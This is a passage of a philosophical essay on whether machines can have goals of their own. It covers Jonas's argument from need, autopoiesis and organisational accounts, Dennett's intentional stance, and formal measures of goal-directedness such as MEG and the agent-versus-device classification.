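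A sheepdog is a useful comparison because people shape its behaviour for their own benefit. Breeders chose its ancestors for the way they chased and circled sheep, and a shepherd trained it by rewarding some of its actions. The dog serves the shepherd's purpose, but when it runs to head off a stray ewe, the dog itself is trying to get in front of her, even if the shepherd is looking the other way. So a goal can belong to the animal that pursues it even if someone else deliberately instilled it. Engineers chose DQN's reward, but that alone does not show that DQN's goal belongs only to them.

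The objector might answer that the shepherd used the dog's existing desire for food and company, whereas DQN wanted nothing before its engineers gave it a reward. But the dog did not choose what it finds rewarding either. Natural selection did much to shape that, and breeders may have influenced it too.

However, food keeps the dog alive, while a higher score does nothing for DQN, which would run just as well if its engineers had rewarded it for losing. Someone who thinks a goal is a system's own only if achieving it is good for that system can therefore deny that DQN has goals of its own. This objection does not depend on who chose the reward, so it would apply equally to a homing device that formed by accident.

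## Does having goals require being alive?

Hans Jonas thought that a thing can have goals only if it has needs. A sheepdog has needs but DQN does not, so on his view DQN cannot have goals. His argument starts from metabolism, the constant exchange of matter through which an organism keeps itself in existence, and does not rely on a vital force like Driesch's.

### Jonas on need

Jonas's argument can be set out in five steps:

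1. An organism exists only as long as it keeps renewing its own material. If it stops, it dies.
2. So it needs food and water, whatever anyone else wants from it, and things can go well or badly for it.
3. A machine exists whether it is running or at rest.
4. So a machine needs nothing, and nothing it does matters to it.
5. Only things with needs can have goals, so machines have none.

A cat's need for food differs from a car's need for petrol because food becomes part of the cat, while petrol passes through the engine without becoming part of it. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) quotes Jonas's remark that a living thing keeps its identity by not keeping the same matter.

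Still, the contrast between running and resting is less sharp than Jonas needs. A tardigrade, a tiny animal that often lives in moss, can dry out, almost stop its metabolism for years, and revive when it gets wet. Jonas could treat this as a pause in a life. A candle flame is a more serious problem. It is lifeless and exists only while it takes in wax vapour and oxygen, yet nobody thinks it is trying to get more wax. Constant renewal is therefore not enough for having needs, let alone goals, so a defender of Jonas has to say what else an organism does.

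### A cell and its membrane

In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that what makes a cell alive is "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self-making". Weber and Varela define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components. These components continuously regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings.

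A cell makes both its own parts and the boundary that holds them together. Its metabolism turns nutrients into fats and proteins. The fats form a membrane, and some of the proteins sit in it and let nutrients in and waste out. The membrane keeps the reacting molecules close enough together for metabolism to continue. If the membrane tears badly, the contents drift apart and metabolism stops, so nothing repairs the membrane. A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, but it doesn't make its wick or a boundary to hold itself together.

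Maturana and Varela did not at first think that this gave a cell any purposes. Their book *Autopoiesis and Cognition* classes living things as a kind of machine, and has a chapter called "Dispensability of Teleonomy" with a section called "Purposelessness". Varela later changed his mind. In the 2002 paper, published after his death, he and Andreas Weber argue that a system that produces itself has a basic purpose, to maintain its own identity, and that this purpose gives meaning to things around it. A sucrose molecule, for example, becomes food when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep going, but only from the bacterium's point of view.

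The definition of autopoiesis had not changed, so something else had to justify the step from "it makes itself" to "it aims to go on making itself". Weber and Varela find the justification in Jonas. We know from our own experience what it is to want to go on living, and we recognise the same striving in other creatures, even in bacteria that swim away from a harmful chemical. This is a poor reason to exclude machines, because we recognise the bacterium's striving by its behaviour, and a machine can steer away from a chemical too. The step remains controversial even among people who accept autopoiesis. *Living systems*, a paper comparing Maturana's approach with the "enactive" one that Varela helped to found, finds that they differ on whether biologists need the language of purpose.

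Weber and Varela also concede that a multicellular animal is not strictly an autopoietic system, because its body as a whole does not construct itself on the same principles as a cell. They say that the animal inherits its autonomy through the organisation of its nervous system. If so, the cat's pursuit of the mouse depends on how its nerves are organised, and we need a further reason to think that a similar organisation in other materials would not be enough for having a goal.

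### How parts can set a standard

The organisational account is an attempt to derive purpose from how a system works, without appealing to our experience of being alive. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) defined a part's function as its contribution to a system whose parts maintain one another. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) used the same idea to explain goals.

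Their central term is "constraint", meaning a structure that channels a flow of matter or energy. An enzyme is a constraint on a chemical reaction because it speeds up the reaction without being used up. A cell's membrane constrains the movement of molecules. A system has "closure" when its constraints depend on one another for their existence. In a cell, for example, enzymes help to build the fats that renew the membrane, and the membrane maintains the conditions in which the enzymes work.

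Some circles of causes lack closure. Rain feeds springs, springs feed rivers, rivers fill lakes, and lake water forms clouds that bring more rain. Mossio and Bich argue that this is only a chain of transformations that happens to return to its starting point. Conditions outside the cycle, such as the sun's heat, are enough to determine what happens in it. A cell, by contrast, makes many of the structures that determine what happens inside it.

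Closure is supposed to give a system its own standard of success. If a cell's membrane leaks badly enough, the cell can no longer make membranes, and soon the membrane will disappear. We can therefore say that a leaking membrane is failing without asking what anybody wants from it. Mossio and Bich identify the cell's goal with the conditions of its own existence. By contrast, a knife's goal has nothing to do with keeping the knife in existence, and the temperature a householder sets on a thermostat doesn't affect whether the thermostat survives. Mossio and Bich complain that cybernetics, which defines a goal as the range within which a mechanism keeps some quantity, does not distinguish a target that a designer chose from one on which the system's existence depends.

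On the organisational account, functions depend only on how a system works now, so the heart and lungs of Davidson's swamp duplicate would have functions from the first heartbeat, even though they have no history. The account therefore does not support the idea that being made by somebody prevents a thing from having goals.

It is less clear that closure provides a standard. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that organisational theories fail to specify norms of this kind, and that some lifeless chemistry meets the definition of autopoiesis without having a purpose. His example is autocatalysis, in which a reaction's products speed up their own production. If each of two chemicals in a flask helps the other to form, a shortage of one makes the other scarce too, and the reaction dies out. It would be odd to say that the first chemical had failed to do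 its job, because the fact that a system will stop unless something happens does not by itself imply that it is supposed to happen.

In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) accepts that the earlier account was too narrow because it concentrated on how systems produce their parts. He now bases purpose on a living system's ability to control its own processes and behaviour so as to maintain itself. When the bacterium *E. coli* runs out of glucose, for example, it can switch on the genes it needs to digest lactose. Nothing in the flask does anything similar. The revision makes the account a better theory of purposive behaviour, but it also makes the bacterium look more like the thermostat, since both have control systems. The remaining difference is that the bacterium's control system keeps the bacterium itself in existence.

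### Nicholson and Jaeger on machines

The philosopher Daniel Nicholson applied this contrast to machines in general. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) reports his argument that a user or designer assigns the function of a hammer, a thermostat or an engine, whereas an organism's processes serve the system that makes those processes possible. Mossio and Bich add that a computer's components do not disintegrate when someone takes the computer apart. All this is true, but only as a generalisation about the machines people have built so far.

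Jaeger makes a more ambitious argument about algorithms. He holds that agents set their own goals. An organism can do so because it manufactures itself, and its first goal, which nobody assigned to it, is to stay alive. An algorithm receives its instructions, data and objective from people, so it always acts on someone else's behalf. Jaeger argues that making an algorithm bigger would not make it an agent, because agency depends on organisation, not size.

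He also argues that computers have the wrong kind of organisation. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs, but a cell has no such separation. Its genes specify enzymes, and the enzymes read and copy the genes. The enzymes work only after folding into the right shape, which requires conditions that the whole cell maintains and no gene encodes. Putting an algorithm in a robot would not give the algorithm this kind of body, since the program would still be separate from the machinery.

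The point about outside objectives is the weakest part of this case. As with the sheepdog, a goal that came from outside can still be one's own, and a bacterium did not choose to value its survival. Jaeger needs to show that a goal is a system's own only if it arises from self-manufacture, and the difference between cells and computers does not show this. A cell has no separate program, but it is hard to see why having one would stop a thing from aiming at something.

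Jaeger also argues that organisms live in a "large world", where problems are ambiguous and ill-defined, while algorithms are confined to a "small world" of well-defined data. He wrote in 2023 that AI research had made very little progress with common sense or ambiguity in 70 years. That claim now looks wrong, because language models routinely interpret vague requests correctly and the diagnostic system MAI-DxO chooses its own questions. Jaeger can call this mimicry, as his title does, but a machine can still do these things without being alive.

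Some philosophers extend the argument from goals to minds. Their "biological objection" is that machines cannot have minds like ours because they are not alive. Thomas Fuchs holds that the primary function of consciousness is to keep the body viable, through feelings such as hunger and pain, and that all higher thought depends on this. He may be right about how animals came to think, but that would not rule out other ways. The objection also needs more than Jaeger's account of agency. Jaeger says that a bacterium can pursue goals without any cognition or intention, and if goals and minds can exist separately in this way, an argument that machines lack one is not yet an argument that they lack the other.

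### Nahas on ways of life

Nahas agrees that organisms have purposes of their own and that ordinary artefacts do not, but he thinks the organisational account focuses too much on how purpose is physically realised and says too little about what goals explain. On his "ecological" account, an agent is a system that pursues a way of life, meaning that its many goal-directed activities fit together over its life cycle. One of his examples is the camouflaged leaf-tailed gecko, which lies flat and still against a tree trunk by day and hunts at night. Its colour would be of little use if it ran about all day, so we understand the colour and the stillness better by seeing how they fit into one way of life.

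Nahas also reverses the usual comparison between organisms and artefacts. He explains an artefact's function by an agent's goal, so nothing would be a corkscrew if nobody had goals. It would therefore be circular to explain what an agent is by treating organisms as if somebody had designed them.

This is a good argument about which idea comes first, but it leaves open whether an artefact that serves an agent could also be an agent itself.

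Nahas acknowledges that the ecological account may be unclear about which systems it applies to. Because the account treats agency as observable, it is hard to settle whether machines have it. Today's machines mostly do isolated jobs and have nothing like a gecko's way of life. But if a robot's activities fitted together over a long working life, the account would need a further condition to exclude it. The obvious candidate is the self-maintenance that the organisational account requires.

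### Goals that do not keep their owner alive

Living things can have goals that don't help them survive. A Pacific salmon swims up a river, spawns and dies, and a hunger striker refuses food. Many everyday goals have just as little to do with survival. McShea and Babcock give the example of someone who sets out to clear the pine cones from his yard and returns to the task after a snack and a text message. They also point out that the organisational view is mainly about self-maintenance, whereas an embryo is becoming something new.

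Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefits to offspring and other relatives. He treats suicide as an exception that takes considerable effort because people have to overcome an instinct to survive. Weber and Varela say the standard is whether an organism maintains its particular identity, not just its existence, and they quote Jonas's question, "duration of what?" But if a hunger striker's identity includes her political convictions, it includes things that her metabolism did not determine, and the account does not show how her political goals arise from self-production.

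These examples refute the claim that every goal must help its owner to survive, but not the claim that only a self-maintaining thing can have goals. The hunger striker's body is still working to keep her alive while she refuses to eat. But her case makes the second claim harder to justify. The argument from need explained why food matters to her, but not why ending an injustice matters to her more. If that goal is her own, something other than its contribution to her survival makes it so. A defender can reply that such goals develop only in creatures that already have needs. That may be how they developed on Earth, but the claim holds only if they could not develop any other way.

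Homer's gods have goals even though they cannot die. Suppose a woman took a pill that made her body indestructible and removed its need for food, air and repair. Jonas's argument implies that she would have no needs and therefore no goals, even if she kept writing her novel and tore up the chapters she disliked. Defenders might reply that she still wants things only because she once had needs, but then having goals does not require having needs now.

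Parasites raise the different problem of which system's purposes a behaviour serves. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* reproduces sexually only in cats, and infected mice can lose their fear of the smell of cats. Capraru argues in *Teleological functional explanations* that this change in behaviour plainly has the function of spreading the parasite. Yet it does not help to maintain the mouse, or the combination of the mouse and the parasites inside it, since a cat that eats the mouse destroys both. The organisational account therefore implies that the change has no function. Sperm cells raise a similar problem, because they help to produce another organism instead of maintaining the one that made them.

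Defenders can answer the case of sperm by treating parents and offspring as one organisation that continues across generations, and they could try the same with the parasite. But a lineage of parasites is not an individual that fears hunger or death, so this reply gives up part of what made Jonas's argument attractive. The mouse also shows that a living body's behaviour can serve something else. The mouse may still have goals of its own, and it need not be trying to get eaten. It may only be exploring a smell that no longer frightens it.

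### Machines that maintain themselves

If having goals depends on self-maintenance, engineers can build machines that partly qualify. In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, called tortoises, that could return to a lit hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. Jonas would say that a tortoise with a flat battery still exists and has lost nothing.

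We could build a machine that has to keep running to remain what it is. Imagine a delivery robot that learns its way around a hospital and stores what it has learned in memory that goes blank without power. If it doesn't reach its charger in time, it loses everything that made it different from other robots of the same model. But if someone replaced the memory with a kind that survives a power cut, the robot would behave exactly as before. It would be strange if this change took away all its goals.

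The organisational account can explain why the memory makes no difference: the robot does not make its own parts in either version. In 2025, Philippe Martin Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues described robots that go a little further. They are made of bars with magnetic ends and can add more bars to their own bodies. But the bars come ready-made, so this is closer to fitting spare parts than to growing.

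*A Matter of Time* offers a way to describe such intermediate cases. López-Díaz and Gershenson object to treating agency as all or nothing, and they separate four conditions that people often run together:

- *Autonomy*: the system regenerates its own constraints while exchanging matter with its surroundings.
- *Goal-directedness*: its activity tends to keep it viable.
- *Agency*: it anticipates possible futures and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings accordingly.
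- *Open-endedness*: it can change the range of things that it is able to do and the standards by which it does them.

They think time connects self-maintenance with anticipation. The parts of a cell wear out at different rates, and the cell has to replace them while enough of the old ones still work. If it started making new transport proteins only after the last had gone, it could no longer take in the materials to make them. Its present activity therefore has to suit a future need, even though the cell has no thoughts about the future.

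These distinctions are useful, though the definition of goal-directedness assumes much of what is in dispute. The hospital robot may look ahead, avoid a crowded corridor and find another lift when one breaks down. But delivering medicine doesn't help keep the robot viable, so under this definition only its trips to the charger are goal-directed. Someone predicting where the robot will go next has just as much reason to consider the medicine as the charger.

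The organisational account explains what is good for a system more convincingly than it explains what the system is aiming at. A late delivery is not bad for the robot in the same way that a leak is bad for a cell. But the robot can still aim to deliver the medicine, just as a person can aim at something that does her no good.

### No present machine, or no possible one?

The claim that today's machines have no goals of their own is weaker than the claim that no artefact could have any. Jonas's argument and the organisational account support the weaker claim, provided that goals require self-maintenance, because phones, cars and chatbots do not build and renew the parts they depend on. Nicholson's contrast also supports it.

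This does not rule out artefacts with goals. Mossio and Bich say that if closure turned up outside biology, they would have to accept that purpose exists there too. They think this very unlikely, and add that anything complex enough to achieve closure would presumably be biological, or "at the edge" of biology. But if a factory's machines mined ore, made chips and rebuilt one another without any help, the account would credit an artefact with goals, whether or not this mutual maintenance made the factory count as alive.

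López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise deny that internally grounded purpose is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. Jaeger goes further and rules out agency in any program that runs on a conventional digital computer. But he also predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory, so his argument excludes one kind of machine rather than all artefacts.

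Some living artefacts already exist. In 2020, Sam Kriegman, Joshua Bongard, Michael Levin and colleagues described "xenobots", which they assembled from the skin and heart cells of frog embryos in shapes designed by a computer program. Xenobots can move about and heal cuts, and they are as much artefacts as a clock is. Anyone who thinks all living things have goals must either accept that some artefacts have them or argue that xenobots are not really organisms. Vitalists can limit their objection to things people build from lifeless materials. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch, but this is a limit of current technique.

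### Is this vitalism?

McShea and Babcock call the view that only living things have purposes "bio-exceptionalism". They ask its defenders to explain why purpose should have appeared exactly when life did, whereas McShea and Babcock's own field theory allows purpose to increase gradually. The challenge is fair, and Mossio and Bich partly meet it by leaving open whether simpler lifeless systems determine themselves to some extent.

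"Bio-exceptionalist" is a better label than "vitalist" for most of these writers. Jaeger says organisms obey the laws of physics and contain the same chemical elements as lifeless things, and Weber and Varela distinguish their view from Driesch's vitalism. López-Díaz and Gershenson, however, warn against "descriptive vitalism", which treats agency as a basic feature of life without explaining how it could emerge from simpler matter. That criticism applies to anyone who says organisms are agents simply because they are alive, but not to someone who identifies the structures involved and explains how each one maintains the others, even if the explanation turns out to be wrong.

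The label also obscures a difference that matters for machines. Driesch held that no arrangement of matter could do what an organism does, so on his view no engineer could build an artefact with purposes of its own. Mossio and Bich hold that the right arrangement of matter is sufficient.

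## Is the goal in the machine or in the eye of the observer?

Jonas and the cyberneticists disagreed about which machines have goals, but both treated having a goal as a fact about the machine itself. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, started instead from an observer trying to predict what the machine will do. He held that a thing has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had them. This raises the worry that, if a goal is only a device for prediction, a machine might have one for some observers and not for others.

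### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett distinguished three strategies of prediction, which he called stances. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works out what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that a thing will do what it was designed to do. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction may fail if something, such as extreme cold, stops the clock from working as designed.

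The third strategy, the *intentional stance*, is to treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs.

We can describe a thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees and believing that it is at 18, and so predict that it will switch the heater on. An engineer can predict this almost as easily from the bending of the metal strip. But a description of the strip leaves out what this thermostat has in common with an electronic one. The two may share no parts, yet the prediction based on wants and beliefs works for both.

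Attributing goals to a machine helps much more when the machine is a chess program. Dennett says that the program will not take your knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook. A typical position has many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen worth considering, so an opponent who assumes that the program wants to win can ignore most of the others. An opponent who tried to predict its moves from the voltages in its chips would make no progress.

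The obvious danger with Dennett's strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it is that it works on everything. Dennett imagined someone saying that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. He answered that we already knew it would not move, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

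Dennett saw "no magic moment" on the way from the thermostat to us at which things we merely treat as believers become real ones. A thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat in particular. But suppose we gave it a camera that could recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, it would become harder to make the device work on a water tank and more reasonable to say that it has beliefs about this room and its temperature.

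### Why Dennett thinks the pattern is real

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a difficulty for this view. Martians with superhuman powers of calculation might predict everything that happens on Wall Street by tracking the particles. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict our behaviour than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat's. This raises the question of whether, from their point of view, we would have no beliefs.

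Dennett replied that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that its success or failure is "perfectly objective". Suppose a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone. But unless they also see that countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. They could correctly predict each of those other cases too and still not notice that in all of them somebody wants the shares.

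In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explained what makes a pattern real. We can always send a picture made of 900 black or white dots by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. On this account, a pattern exists if some description is more efficient than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so the pattern can exist without an actual observer.

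Dennett applied this to a chess player built inside the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. These rules are the whole physics of this world and have nothing to do with chess, yet a large enough arrangement of cells can run a chess program. We could predict the program's next move by following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Or we could work out which cells stand for which moves, find the best move available, and predict that the program will play it. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break it, but it takes vastly less calculation.

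The same account allows two real patterns to conflict. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones have different theories of what their acquaintance Ella believes and wants. Both predict her well over the years, and each treats his errors as noise, but they sometimes make opposite predictions about important decisions. Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact that made one theory right, and the choice between them would then be up to the observer. If he is right, a machine can objectively be pursuing something even if nothing settles which of two similar goals it has.

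### Does a goal need somebody to care about it?

A cruder view really would put goals in the eye of the beholder. Faced with the marble that rolls back to the bottom of its bowl, a defender of the system-property theory might say that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it returns to. Bedau raised three objections to this:

1. There would be no goal-directed systems if there were no human beings. But woodpeckers would hunt for grubs whether or not people had ever existed.
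2. People don't care about most of the goals that things have. There are probably living things that nobody will ever discover, and nobody takes an interest in what they are after.
3. Interest is not enough, since even a large bet on the marble would not give it a goal.

A defender could try to answer the first two objections by requiring only that the system *would* interest somebody. But that strengthens the third, because almost anything might interest somebody.

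Dennett's view avoids all three, since it depends on how well a description predicts and not on whether anyone cares. The woodpecker's behaviour would have the same pattern even if nobody were there to describe it. Betting on the marble does not make "it wants to reach the bottom" a better predictor of its path than the law of gravity. But to apply this view to harder cases, we need a way to compare the two kinds of description.

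### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that gives its output for each input. They describe an "agent" by a goal, and work out what something pursuing that goal would do. The observer starts with even odds between the two, watches the system, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent, given the behaviour) = P(behaviour if agent) / [P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device)]

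Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or many possible rules, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. A device description therefore gets little support if only one rule in a trillion would have produced the behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues use three of Dennett's examples to illustrate the classifications they expect. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the target". The network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, a go-playing program, is an agent, because a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. This holds even if the network only reacts to the current position and never looks ahead. By the same reasoning,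 a complete table of winning chess moves would also be an agent. Anyone who thinks that a chess engine aims at winning but the table does not therefore needs a criterion other than prediction to distinguish them.

The method was tested on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In this test, a device reacts only to its last move and what is in the next square, while an agent tries to reach one of the balloons and sometimes makes a mistake.

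| What the triangle does | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device, almost certainly |
| Follows the walls, turning when one blocks its way | Device, almost certainly |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, by more than 900 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent, by nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device, with probability 0.92 |

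The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions would seldom have led there. The random walk shows a limit of the method. Neither description fits it well, and it is classed as a "device" only because that description fits slightly better.

In another test the triangle headed towards one balloon and then switched to another. It came out as an agent when the observer's list of possible agents included ones that change their minds, but the device description fitted better when the list left them out. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective in the sense that it depends on what the observer knew and considered beforehand. But an observer who forgot that agents can change their minds has overlooked something, and correcting that oversight is different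 from choosing a point of view.

### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also started from Dennett but asked *how* goal-directed a system is. Their score is the extent to which we can predict a system's behaviour better than chance by supposing that it has a given goal. They call it "maximum entropy goal-directedness", or MEG. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

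MEG = max over *q* of E [ Σ ( log *q*(D | Pa) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

D is a decision, Pa is the information it can depend on, and *n* is the number of options. The sum runs over all the decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. Each *q* is a model of how something with the supposed goal might behave. There is one model for each level of success the system could achieve, and each is as random as possible while still achieving that level, so the prediction relies only on the goal and the system's competence. The maximum picks out the model that predicts best.

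Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor and sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right. It goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. To score it for the goal of getting cheese:

1. The possible models are "go towards the cheese with probability *p*", for every *p* from 0 to 1. The best predictor is the one with *p* = 0.9.
2. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325.
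3. For a coin toss, the figure is ln 0.5 = −0.693.
4. The score is the difference, −0.325 − (−0.693) = 0.368, or about 0.37 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.)

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last two rows look odd because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs towards it. The scores are equal because both behaviours are equally unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance.

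They also tried the measure on a simulated agent crossing a windy grid beside a cliff. The best possible agent scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but only 18.9 when they extended the goal to a strip four squares long, because there were then more ways to succeed by luck.

The measure compares a goal with chance, not with a mechanical explanation, so the marble again counts as having a goal. A marble on the left of its bowl rolls right, and a marble on the right rolls left. If we count the direction of each roll as a decision and reaching the bottom as the goal, the marble scores 0.69 every time, the same as the perfect mouse. The score also adds up over decisions, so a marble nudged a hundred times scores 69. MacDermott and colleagues could answer that they measure how well behaviour fits a goal, and that whether something simpler also explains it is a separate question. That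 is reasonable, but then a high score alone does not show that a machine has a goal. We would also need a comparison like the one in "Agents and Devices".

### Black holes, baked beans and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a score shows only how well a system fits the formal model someone has chosen for it. Some of their arguments are much better than others.

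One example replaces a mouse's cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it runs. Any way of running, even at random, is then optimal for reaching the black hole. If behaving optimally for a goal makes a system goal-directed, the mouse seems to be pursuing the black hole whatever it does.

MacDermott and colleagues can answer this objection because they proved that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. If every way of behaving has the same result, the most random way to get that result is to act at random. The supposed goal then predicts behaviour no better than chance, so the score is zero even for a mouse that always runs left. The same reasoning covers a stone supposed to crave cheese and a mouse that looks for cheese where there is none.

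Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede this, though they think it depends on how one sets up the model. They add that a score of zero does not show that the mouse lacks the goal if no other score is possible. That is correct, and MacDermott and colleagues say themselves that a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean that there is no goal. To test whether a mouse wants to fall into a black hole, we would have to put it in a situation where it could avoid falling in.

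The argument about how finely we describe goals is more serious. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any piece do? Does it want to eat the cheese now, keep it for later, or just stop being hungry? As with Scheffler's cat at the mousehole, the behaviour may fit all of these descriptions. We can also add another condition to any of them and ask whether the mouse's goal includes it.

In the windy grid, the agent with the four-square strip was the best possible agent for reaching *any* part of the strip, and it scored 18.9 for that goal. But it always went to the nearest part, and when MacDermott and colleagues had a program search for the goal that best predicted its behaviour, the score rose to 35.4. The measure thus gave a higher score to a narrower goal than to the one that had produced the behaviour. They also proved that if the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through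 whether it gets the cheese, its score for the cheese will always be at least as high as its score for the hunger, which makes it hard to tell means from ends.

Experiments can separate many of these goals. We could start the agent at the far end of the strip, or offer the mouse some bread. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that a system's true goals should keep predicting its behaviour when circumstances change, while goals that merely happened to fit should not. No series of experiments will rule out every finer description, but the same is true of people. Dennett gives the example of a customer who asks for some baked beans and a waiter who replies, "Yes sir. How many?" The customer wants beans even though he has no answer to the waiter's question.

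A related problem is harder to fix. MacDermott and colleagues admit that the score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher chooses to look at, and the formula does not specify which to include. Any system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a chatbot for producing its own text would tell us little. But if the researcher leaves out the outcome that the system is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

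In their third argument, Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse. If mouse A runs away from the cheese, mouse B has to judge whether A is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice now depends on how the other reasons, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If mouse B has fixed habits, we can treat it as part of mouse A's surroundings and use the measure as before. If both adapt to each other, we may be unable to calculate a score at all. But a quantity we can't calculate can still be objective. For example, nobody can work out whether White wins at chess with perfect play, though the answer doesn't depend on the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that the absence of a measurement is not evidence of absence.

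They also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a second program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned, but this program did no better than guessing. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, though they acknowledge that the second program may have been at fault. A more basic weakness is that the networks only learned to sort data points into classes, so by Butlin's test they had no goals.

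The remaining claim, that a score depends on the researcher's choices, is true, but it does not put the goal in the eye of the observer. Whether a key fits depends on which lock we try it in, but anyone who tries the same key in the same lock will get the same result. Likewise, once someone has chosen the outcomes and the possible goals, the score is the same whoever calculates it. Rajcic and Søgaard have good reason to deny that a machine has a single, absolute degree of goal-directedness. But they do not show that there is no fact about whether it is pursuing a particular outcome in a particular setting, and they do not object to using such measures where the assumptions are explicit and suit the case.

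Their own proposal is to put agents in realistic simulations and watch for signs such as persistence, without assuming that the agents have internal goals. This avoids guessing about inner states, but the observer still has to choose which outcomes to consider, because looking for persistence requires deciding what the agent might be persisting in.

### Kinds and degrees of agency

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, it may be a mistake to ask simply whether a machine is an agent. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) describes several attempts to rate systems on multiple dimensions instead. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders grade systems by how far they interact with their surroundings, act autonomously and adapt. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of a system's goals and the generality of its abilities.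 On their measures, a chess engine would rate higher than a thermostat for goal complexity but hardly higher for generality.

Profiles of this kind are useful for comparing machines, but we can't use them to determine whether the machines really have goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade how complex a system's goals are, which presupposes that it has some. Leonard Dung includes goal-directedness itself among the dimensions of agency.

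Fourie thinks such profiles also leave open what type of agency a system has, and proposes three distinctions: moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Together these give eight types, which Fourie sorts by how widely people accept them.

| Type of agency | Human | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral | Conventional: an adult who can answer for what she does | Controversial: an AI system with moral duties |
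| Individual, legal | Conventional: someone who signs a contract | Controversial: an animal or an AI system that can act in law |
| Collective, moral | Contested: a nation that shares the blame for a war | Contested: a company with moral duties |
| Collective, legal | Contested: a people that owes reparations | Conventional: a company that can sue and be sued |

Distinguishing legal from moral agency divides the question about machines without answering it. Legal agency depends on what people decide. A parliament could give delivery robots the power to make contracts without changing how the robots behave. Moral agency requires much more than having a goal, since a cat stalking a mouse has a goal and nobody holds the cat morally responsible. A machine could therefore pursue a goal without being either kind of agent. The distinction is still helpful because it shows that machines might be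 trying to do things even if none can be held responsible.

The same dispute arises in the table over companies. According to Fourie, Manuel Velasquez holds that only individual people literally have intentions and that we speak of companies only *as if* they had them, much as Searle says of computers. Christian List replies that social scientists could not make sense of what firms, courts and states do without treating them as agents with goals, so we should accept that they are such agents. This is close to Dennett's argument about the stockbroker. If the argument works for a firm, which has no metabolism and no brain of its own, it ought to work for a chess program too, unless the firm has goals only because the people in it do.

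## What do experiments on AI systems show about their goals?

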